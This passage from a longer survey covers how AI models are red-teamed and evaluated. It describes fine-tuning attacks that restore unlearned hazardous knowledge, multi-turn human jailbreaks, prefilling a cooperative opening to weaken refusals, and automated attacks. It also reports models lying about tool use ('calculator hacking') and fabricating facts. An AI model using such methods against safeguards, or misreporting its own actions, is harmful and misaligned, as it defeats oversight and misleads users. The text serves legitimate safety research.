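- In a fine-tuning attack, they train the model a little further on new examples, which changes its weights.

Embeddings and activations are easier to search than text because they can change by any amount. Testers can therefore follow the gradient directly, whereas GCG has to try out whole replacement tokens.

Fine-tuning produces a different model, and testers then ask that model ordinary questions that a deployed system could receive. A failure shows what somebody could turn the original model into, but concluding anything about the original model's own behaviour requires a further argument.

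### Knowledge that unlearning had only hidden

Che and colleagues mainly tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove one body of knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. They started from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and used eight methods to remove biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

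Unlearning is of little use if it ruins the model, so they scored each version as follows:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

The original model scores 0. A model that can only guess on WMDP-Bio but has lost nothing else scores 1.

The researchers attacked every version with five prompt attacks: GCG, BEAST, PAIR, another token search called AutoPrompt, and a prompt they wrote by hand. They also used six tampering attacks: an embedding attack, an activation attack, three kinds of fine-tuning, and pruning, which deletes the least important 15% of the weights. Each attack had to use the same change for every question, so it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the best version from each method.

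| Unlearning method | Unlearning score | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation Noising | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
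| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient Difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best prompt attack on Representation Rerouting recovered only two points of accuracy, while the best tampering attack recovered 40, so the method would look successful to anyone limited to prompts. Only Tamper Attack Resistance kept accuracy low under every attack, and that model often had difficulty producing fluent text.

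Most of the biology knowledge was probably still in the models before fine-tuning and did not have to be taught again. A single training step on 64 examples from biology papers in the non-hazardous part of the data raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and that is very little material from which to relearn a subject. The paper reports that all its fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, although its list of settings includes runs of up to 50.

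### How well tampering predicts prompt attacks

For a hosted model, these results matter only if they indicate what some untried prompt could do. Che and colleagues used the five prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks not yet invented.

They found that the models most vulnerable to tampering were broadly also the most vulnerable to prompt attacks when, of the tampering methods, they used the embedding attack, the activation attack, pruning, or fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. They then tried to predict the highest success that any prompt attack would reach on each model. Predictions from other prompt attacks alone had a fit of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and adding tampering results raised it to 0.83. Tampering results did not consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks.

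They also checked whether tampering gives a conservative estimate, meaning one at least as high as the best prompt attack achieves. On 64 of the 65 models, the more successful of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat all five prompt attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute provided a harder test with a prompt attack that it kept secret from the co-authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. But the correlations were weaker than before, and the results of most kinds of tampering on WMDP-Bio did little to predict the models' results on the institute's own biology test.

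The researchers repeated the comparison for jailbreaks, using nine published variants of the same Llama model. On the eight variants trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks. It did not on the ninth, which its developer had trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning also generally did not beat Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that spreads its prompts over several messages.

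These counts overstate the evidence. All the models descend from one small Llama model, and most of the 65 are successive snapshots from eight training runs, so 64 out of 65 amounts to far fewer independent confirmations. The prompt attacks were also at a disadvantage, since real attackers can tailor a prompt to each request.

### What a conservative estimate supports

Let p be the accuracy that the best possible typed prompt would achieve, and t the accuracy after tampering. If the estimate is conservative,

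t ≥ p.

A low t then means that p is low too, which supports the claim that no reachable prompt will extract the knowledge, even though nobody has tried every such prompt. A high t shows only that p is no higher than t. For the model with Representation Rerouting, p would lie between 28%, which a known prompt achieves, and 66%.

An operator who reported 66% as the risk of a hosted chatbot could be overstating it by as much as 38 points, and might withhold a useful product. Reporting 28% instead would assume that no attacker will ever improve on five known attacks. In this experiment, the only model that kept t low struggled to write, so the cautious test cleared no model that anyone would want to deploy.

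Nothing guarantees that t ≥ p, either. Every typed prompt corresponds to some sequence of embeddings, so a proof that no embeddings cause a failure would cover all prompts, as Pierazzi and colleagues' proofs about feature vectors cover real programs. But Che and colleagues ran limited searches, which cannot rule out failures from embeddings they did not try. Fine-tuning lacks even this connection to prompts because it changes the model. The inequality is a pattern in Che and colleagues' data, and it did not hold for the secret attack on five models.

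### Whether outside auditors need the internals

Developers decide how much of this outside auditors can do. Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while those with white-box access can also examine the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that the public will only use as a black box.

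Part of their argument is that access to gradients helps auditors find failing prompts faster. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a gradient search on an open model. Users can type the resulting prompts, so a team that tests only inputs a deployed system can receive could accept this part of the argument.

The rest of the argument defends tests that no user could carry out. Some failures are easier to provoke by changing a model's activations, which represent ideas more abstractly than text does. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, which auditors are unlikely to guess. Casper and colleagues cite several studies of image models in which resistance to activation attacks indicated resistance to ordinary ones. They also want auditors to fine-tune models, because this can bring out abilities that safety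 training has hidden.

A model's internals can also provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by matching its answers to their politics. Examples of even-handed answers cannot rule this out. But if nobody can tell from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably cannot adapt its answers to that information. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

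One objection to these tests is that their results may not apply to the deployed system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. A failure found after fine-tuning has no such guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the questions that auditors asked the version in use. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

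A more practical worry is that an auditor who receives the weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. They acknowledge that nobody has yet designed remote access that is both flexible and secure, because auditors might be able to reconstruct the weights from the results of certain computations.

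Testing a model by changing its internals takes little computation. By Che and colleagues' count, a fine-tuning attack ran the model forward at most 16 times, compared with at least 5,120 for GCG. Staff time is a bigger burden, because finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months. Casper and colleagues want developers to share their code and settings so that auditors can avoid repeating this work.

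### When attackers can get the weights

The objection about relevance no longer applies once a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them. Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a model, and Che and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. In all these cases, a test without fine-tuning leaves out something that attackers can do. Yet Che and colleagues found no report that Meta's red teams had tried tampering with the models before Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

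Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that developers usually measure how often a model refuses unsafe requests, which tests only the version they release. The team imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not the means to train such a model from scratch.

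The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Rewarding compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% and left general ability intact. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking contests with a browser and a command line.

Fine-tuning had its clearest effect on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts. Red-teamers who tested only the released version would have measured its refusals, which an attacker with the weights can remove.

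The team also examined whether publishing the model would add to existing risks. They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models compared, often by a small margin, but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

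Training for hacking raised scores on professional-level contest problems only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and OpenAI considered their results when deciding to release it. Their comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the added risk, because they fine-tuned only gpt-oss and the other models might also have improved with such training. However, a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because they used small training sets and simple tools, which they list among the study's limitations. They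 also warn that a series of slightly more capable models could eventually reach a dangerous level even if each release adds little risk.

### The EU's rules for eliciting capabilities

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes rules on how developers of the most advanced models should test them. Under its chapter on safety and security, companies that sign have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that draw out what a model can do, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and extra tools. At a minimum, they have to do two things:

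- "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario"
- "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model the same tools that it will have in products.

Where appropriate, evaluation teams should also get access to activations, gradients and the model versions with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented". Independent outside evaluators should get the same access. Companies must use such evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

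The rules therefore call for testing under realistic conditions of use and with whatever changes a likely attacker could make. If a company publishes its weights, attackers can fine-tune the model, so evaluators have to fine-tune it too. For a hosted model, whether they have to depends more on the risk scenarios, which the company writes itself. Fine-tuning would be relevant in a scenario where somebody steals the weights, and the code lists vulnerability to theft among the sources of risk to consider. The code also calls for companies to test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, to the extent that their case for safety relies on those safeguards.

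The code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, without adding obligations of its own. The Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use fines to enforce its requirements for general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of them concern safety, security and independent evaluations, but the Commission has not named the companies that received them.

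## The same language model behind a chat window and a programming interface

Companies that keep a model's weights private usually sell access to it in two ways. Consumers type into a chat window, and software developers send requests from their own programs through an API. The same model may answer both groups, but they can't send it the same inputs, so each product has its own R, the set of inputs that can reach the model.

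### What each interface lets a user control

In a chat window, the provider normally writes the system prompt, and the user adds one message at a time. Through an API, the developer's program usually sends the whole conversation again with every request. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models shows this conversation as a list of messages labelled "user" or "assistant". Because the developer's program supplies the whole list, it can include answers that the model never gave.

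Users of a chat window can steer the conversation, but every earlier answer in it really came from the model, just as KataGo chooses where half the stones go when someone plays Go against it. An API caller can write the model's earlier answers themselves, which is like setting up the board by hand.

| What a user may control or see | Typical chat window | Typical API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider writes it | Caller writes it |
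| The model's earlier answers | User can only steer them | Caller can rewrite them |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Rarely adjustable | Often adjustable |
| Probabilities of the model's output words | Hidden | Sometimes visible |

Not every product follows this pattern. Some chat windows let users choose the temperature, and *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial guide to that model's API, lists temperature among the settings that the API rejects with an error.

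The system prompt, the earlier answers and the sampling settings all affect the response, so control over them enlarges R. Output probabilities give only search access, so a team testing a chat product can use them to find a prompt and then type it into the chat window.

### A conversation that only the API continues

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, describe a case in which the interface alone determined whether a failure was reachable. They tested CYGNET, Gray Swan AI's hardened version of Llama 3, which has a "circuit breaker" that detects harmful content. The chat website ends the conversation as soon as the circuit breaker triggers, but the API lets the user continue.

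The testers used the API to try to obtain 240 kinds of harmful answer. They obtained 169 before the circuit breaker triggered, and another 17 only by continuing afterwards. A chat user's conversation would have ended before any of those 17, so the success rate was 70.4% for a chat user and 77.5% for an API user.

A developer building a product on the API has to deal with all 186 failures. For the operator of the chat website, the 17 are false failures as long as the website keeps ending those conversations. Li and colleagues inferred the chat figure from the API tests and did not repeat the conversations on the website, where another filter might have stopped a few more.

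### What single-message tests had missed

Li and colleagues worked mainly at Scale AI, a company that does red-teaming for AI developers. They ran the study because researchers had mostly tested defences against automated, single-message attacks, although people normally send a chatbot several messages. The reported success rates of such attacks were near zero against some of the defences.

The team tested four defences for Llama 3. CYGNET and Representation Rerouting (RR), one of the unlearning methods in the previous section, disrupt the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model while an attack alters its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse at any point in an answer.

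The testers were experienced red-teamers, and most had tested at least three frontier models before release. They could hold a conversation with the model and choose among three temperature settings, but they could not see output probabilities, edit the model's earlier answers or write the beginning of its next one. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per harmful request. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch. A human reviewer and GPT-4o both had to confirm each success.

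For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the three defences with public weights. In the last column, a request counts as successful if any of the attacks worked.

| Defence | People, in conversation | Automated attacks, one message |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own figure) |

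About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one message. In one common tactic, each message looks harmless, but together they make a harmful request. GCG and another of the automated attacks used the model's weights and gradients, which the human testers did not have, but these attacks had a narrower choice of inputs and found fewer failures.

The table can't show how much of the difference came from the extra messages, because people also had more time, more varied ideas and a choice of temperature, and nobody asked them to try with a single message. Li and colleagues warn against reading the two columns as a one-to-one comparison. The comparison is even weaker for CYGNET, whose developers may have used a different system prompt. But the claim that these failures exist doesn't depend on the comparison. On every defence, the testers found failures for more than half of the requests,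 using conversations that an ordinary chat interface permits but the earlier tests had left out.

CYGNET's developers had also tried an attack that no user could carry out, altering the model's embeddings. It succeeded 7.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for ordinary conversation. The set-ups differed, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to show that testing a model with an attack on its internals can badly underestimate what people can do by typing. The 7.9% figure does not cover fine-tuning, which Che and colleagues mainly relied on for their conservative estimates.

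The testers also questioned a model that had undergone RMU, one of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested. They recovered the unlearned knowledge on about 11 more of the 43 biology questions than all six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. They had no technical training in biosecurity and spent 240 hours on the work.

### Automated attacks on newer models

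These results are from 2024 and concern small models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three much stronger Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) through an API. The attacks had access only to the text the API returned.

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and ran two kinds of attack on all three models. In TAP, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the promising ones and rewrites them based on the replies. In PAP, the attacking model rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to classify the answer as harmful.

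| Model | TAP and PAP combined | TAP, counting only prompts that got a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 10.1% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 9.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 12.1% |

Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the TAP prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. An attacker gains nothing from a missing reply, so the middle column is the better guide to the hosted product. The last column shows how the models behave when they do reply, and there they differ much less.

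Franco, the white paper's only author, heads the security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The institute develops HackAgent, the tool that ran the attacks, so it has an interest in showing that the tool finds failures. The judges were a real check on the tool, since they confirmed as few as 15.5% of the successes it flagged for one combination of model and attack. But one judge found only 20.0% of the reviewed answers harmful, while the other four found between 58% and 67% harmful, so a different panel could have produced quite different rates.

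Judges can also mistake a confident but wrong answer for a dangerous one. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether the steps in such answers were correct and in a workable order. On three of four public benchmarks, they reclassified 22.1% to 51.0% of the sampled successes as invalid.

Fable 5.1's position is less certain than it looks in the table, because Franco tested it some months later with a newer attacking model. He also argues that a success rate of this size, at millions of interactions a day, means a steady stream of harmful outputs, but this applies an attack success rate to ordinary traffic. The actual number of harmful outputs would depend on how many people attack the product and how long they can continue before the provider stops them.

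### A benchmark made of single messages

Franco chose his own requests, attacks and judges, so his figures are hard to compare with anyone else's. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, is trying to provide a common test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives the first complete results.

The benchmark works as follows:

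1. Testers choose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy.
2. They send each request in plain words, as a single message with no earlier conversation.
3. They send it again after rewriting it with known jailbreak techniques.
4. A group of AI judges labels every answer as safe or unsafe.

The main result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

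The testers control only the message. They don't need to know the system prompt or whether there is a filter in front of the model, so they can run the same test on a bare model or a finished product. Almost any text product can receive a single message, so most of these inputs are in R for both chat windows and APIs. Using the same requests and judges in both conditions also helps separate the effect of the attacks from a system's ordinary behaviour.

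Maple and colleagues tested eight models with public weights, all hosted by the company Together AI. They had selected ten but lost two when Together AI changed its service shortly afterwards. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The largest increase was for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encodings and similar disguises did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

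The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models. Three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the judges didn't understand. The results don't show which explanation is right.

The judges are a larger problem. On a set of answers that people had labelled, they missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If p is the true share of unsafe answers, judges with those error rates would flag

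0.836p + 0.379(1 − p)

of all answers. This is at least 37.9% even if every answer is safe, yet the benchmark reports only 18.65% under attack. The judges must therefore have made fewer false accusations in the benchmark than on the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark produced more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Without knowing how many fewer, nobody can correct the reported rates. Maple and colleagues themselves advise against treating them as precise and use them mainly to grade systems relative to each other.

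The rates also can't be used to estimate θ, the failure rate in operation, because the team chose requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely and most had answered safely.

A single message is easy to standardise, but the benchmark leaves out longer conversations, where Li and colleagues found most of the failures they recorded. It also leaves out images, tools and any attack that adapts to the system's replies. The team postponed testing closed commercial models, partly because their terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing. Attackers can download the weights of the eight models it did test, so they can do far more than send one message.

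### Whether to test the product or the model

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red teams should attack products first and then whole systems, under threat models that match what real attackers can do. In their terms, a product is an application built on a model, and a system is the product together with its monitoring, staff and users.

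The same answer can be harmless in one product and harmful in another. A product for novelists may need to describe violence that a children's maths tutor should not. Tools and memory can also make a product dangerous even if its model is safe.

Another reason is that the operator of a hosted product can respond to an attack by banning an account, or by patching a weakness before many people exploit it. An attack that needs a thousand openly harmful queries may work on a copy of the model in a laboratory, but in the product, the attacker can send the last query only if the account has not been banned during the first 999. If a few users send most of the harmful requests, banning them prevents much of the harm. Bans work for harms that build up over many answers, but they come too late for an answer that could be catastrophic by itself.

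All five researchers worked at Scale AI, and two had helped run the 2024 study, which the roadmap cites as evidence for testing longer conversations. The company has a commercial interest in tests that need skilled people, which is a reason to look for independent evidence, although the argument about bans and patches doesn't depend on who makes it.

The case for testing the model is that one model can serve thousands of products, many of them from small companies without a red team. Wang, Knight and colleagues acknowledge that a general jailbreak found in one product can make many others vulnerable. They also recommend testing each safeguard separately, because a strong filter can hide weaknesses in the model that will matter if the filter changes. The CYGNET results suggest that many findings apply to both interfaces, although they cover only one product and one difference between its interfaces.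 Of the 186 failures that testers found through the API, 169 (91%) did not depend on the feature that the chat website lacks.

Reusing results also saves work. Suppose a developer finds 20 failures in a model that 500 products use. If the operator of one product needs five minutes to test each failure there, it can learn in under two hours which of the 20 are reachable, without searching for them from scratch.

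This works for failures, but a good result is harder to reuse. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C).

M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding, which includes the system prompt, memory, tools and user interface. C is the context, including who the users are and who supervises the system. Testing M alone can't establish B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

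They give the example of two hospitals that use the same model to advise on drugs. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medication and allergies first. When asked about a drug interaction, the first system answers at once and the second waits until it has the missing facts, a difference that no test of the shared weights can reveal.

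Testers may not be able to score the model and the scaffolding separately and then combine the scores, because the scaffolding's effect can depend on the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three frontier models the same instructions to help users check the models' answers, and compared the results with those from simpler set-ups, using 180 transcripts in total. The instructions raised one model's score for helping users check answers to the maximum and left another's unchanged. They also examined 16 benchmarks and found that none measured whether a system helps users check its answers.

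The experiment measured helpfulness to users, not resistance to attack, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The formula applies to both, however, and it also means that a clean product test in one hospital does not establish that the other is safe, because S and C differ between the hospitals too. Vishwarupe and colleagues still consider model tests useful for what they measure. An operator can take a list of known failures from such tests, but it needs to test its own product before claiming that the product is safe.

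### When a provider withdraws a control

Even a careful test of a product can go out of date if the product changes but keeps its name. One example is prefilling, which lets an API caller write the first words of an answer for the model to continue. Developers used it mainly to control the format, for instance by starting the answer with an opening bracket so that the model would return a list.

Prefilling, which chat users normally can't do, can also weaken a model's refusals. Li and colleagues cite research that describes safety training as "only a few tokens deep", meaning it mostly affects how an answer begins. If the caller has already written a cooperative beginning, the model may continue where it would otherwise have refused.

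Anthropic offered prefilling through its API up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and withdrew it with the 4.6 models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *migration guide* confirms that a prefilled request returns an error on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a developer forum post from June 2026, quotes the error: "The conversation must end with a user message." The interface states and checks this precondition, like a "require" clause in Eiffel.

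Suppose a red team found 30 failures in Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the API, and ten of them needed prefilling. Chat users could have caused at most 20. When the team repeats its tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ten tests that use prefilling return errors. Counting these errors as passes would make the new model look safer even if its behaviour had not changed, while leaving them out would not show whether it would still fail after a prefilled beginning. API users can still cause the ten failures in the old model while the API serves it, and could become able to cause them in the new one if Anthropic restored prefilling.

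In May 2026, Anthropic began to let callers of Claude Opus 4.8 insert new system messages mid-conversation, which added inputs to R. It has since made it harder to change earlier parts of a conversation. Its newer models return their reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which callers send back with the next request. For affected accounts, Anthropic now rejects a request if the system prompt, tools or messages before such a block have changed. Callers can still make these changes if they drop the block, but the model then doesn't receive that reasoning.

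According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, this check is on by default only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Two customers can therefore send the same altered conversation to the same model on the same day, and only the one with the older account will get an answer. A red team that edits earlier messages in its tests needs to record when it opened its account.

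## Replaying real conversations to predict failures after release

To estimate θ, the failure rate in operation, testers have to draw their inputs from Q, the mix of inputs users send. None of the jailbreak studies did this, because their testers chose requests they expected to cause trouble. A company that runs a chat service has records of this mix, at least for the model it already offers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's records to predict how new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, a method they call deployment simulation.

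### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose model Y is in use, and its developer wants to know how the planned successor, model X, will behave. The developer does the following:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
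4. For each kind of misbehaviour, write fixed instructions that tell another language model how to recognise it. The share of answers that this grader flags is the forecast.
5. After releasing X, apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare the rates.

Let p(x) be the chance that X misbehaves in a given way after prefix x. Then

forecast = Σ Q_Y(x) p(x) and real rate = Σ Q_X(x) p(x),

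where Q_Y and Q_X are the mixes of prefixes that the two models receive. The two sums are close if people use X much as they used Y. The developer also has to reproduce the product accurately, because otherwise p(x) in the simulation differs from p(x) in use.

Every prefix comes from a real conversation with the product, so the method avoids the kind of false failure that Randoop produced. However, Y wrote the earlier answers in a long prefix, and X might never have given them. Such a prefix may lie outside R for X, just as a Go position lies outside R if KataGo would never play into it. This was a minor source of error in the GPT-5.4 study.

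### Four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They tracked 11 categories of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine categories of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

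They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already publishes these tests with its models, but they cover only nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other method assumes that each rate will be the same as for the previous model.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

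### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. In the nine categories that both methods cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where its tests produced no failures for any of the models and so predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases involve the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts, and simulation was right in all four, compared with two for Challenging Prompts. When the researchers included smaller changes too, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

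The researchers focus on large changes because these are important for release decisions. That is reasonable, but the 92% accuracy is for categories that changed by a factor of 1.5, which can be identified only after the release. A developer therefore cannot tell beforehand which forecasts belong to the more reliable group.

### Predicting the rates

The forecasts also estimate rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 answers might correspond to a real rate of 10. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation.

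The researchers had predicted that simulation would beat both simpler methods on GPT-5.4. If a grader flags K of N answers and the forecast rate was f, the forecast's score is

−[ K log f + (N − K) log(1 − f) ] / N.

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when f equals the observed rate. Simulation scored better than the assumption that nothing would change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows rates for six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 answers.

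| Category | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Forecast | Rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

A few categories determined the result. Simulation's advantage on lying about tools, which became three times as common, roughly offset its disadvantage on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the simpler method is certain to be wrong by at least that much in those categories, so the comparison favors simulation.

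Simulation outperformed the estimates from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as a confirmed prediction, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcome. The difference was not statistically significant with the forecasts they had registered before release (p = 0.13). Challenging Prompts was also at a disadvantage because the team had to convert its scores into rates with a line fitted to only three earlier models per category.

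### Calculator hacking and the simulated environment

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers know of from these ChatGPT releases. They later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit would have revealed it before users encountered it. A list of tests written in advance would probably have missed calculator hacking because nobody had thought of it.

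The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less useful. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 21 times as high. The forecast also implied that the problem would almost disappear, when in fact it became three times as common.

To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release with GPT-5.4. This gave them three rates for each category:

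- GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations (the original forecast)
- GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from its own conversations
- GPT-5.4 in actual use

The change in prefixes explains any gap between the first two, and the simulation explains any gap between the last two, which share the same model and mix of prefixes. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

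The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software that runs it for customers, which they have since corrected. In Chouldechova and colleagues' notation, the team had realistic prompts P but the wrong configuration φ. A test input built from real messages may therefore still be unreachable.

### Simulating the tools

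Tools make the configuration particularly hard to reproduce. A coding agent (a model that does programming tasks by running commands) may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many depend on files or websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' replies in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same task to identify the real one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the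 time. With it, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

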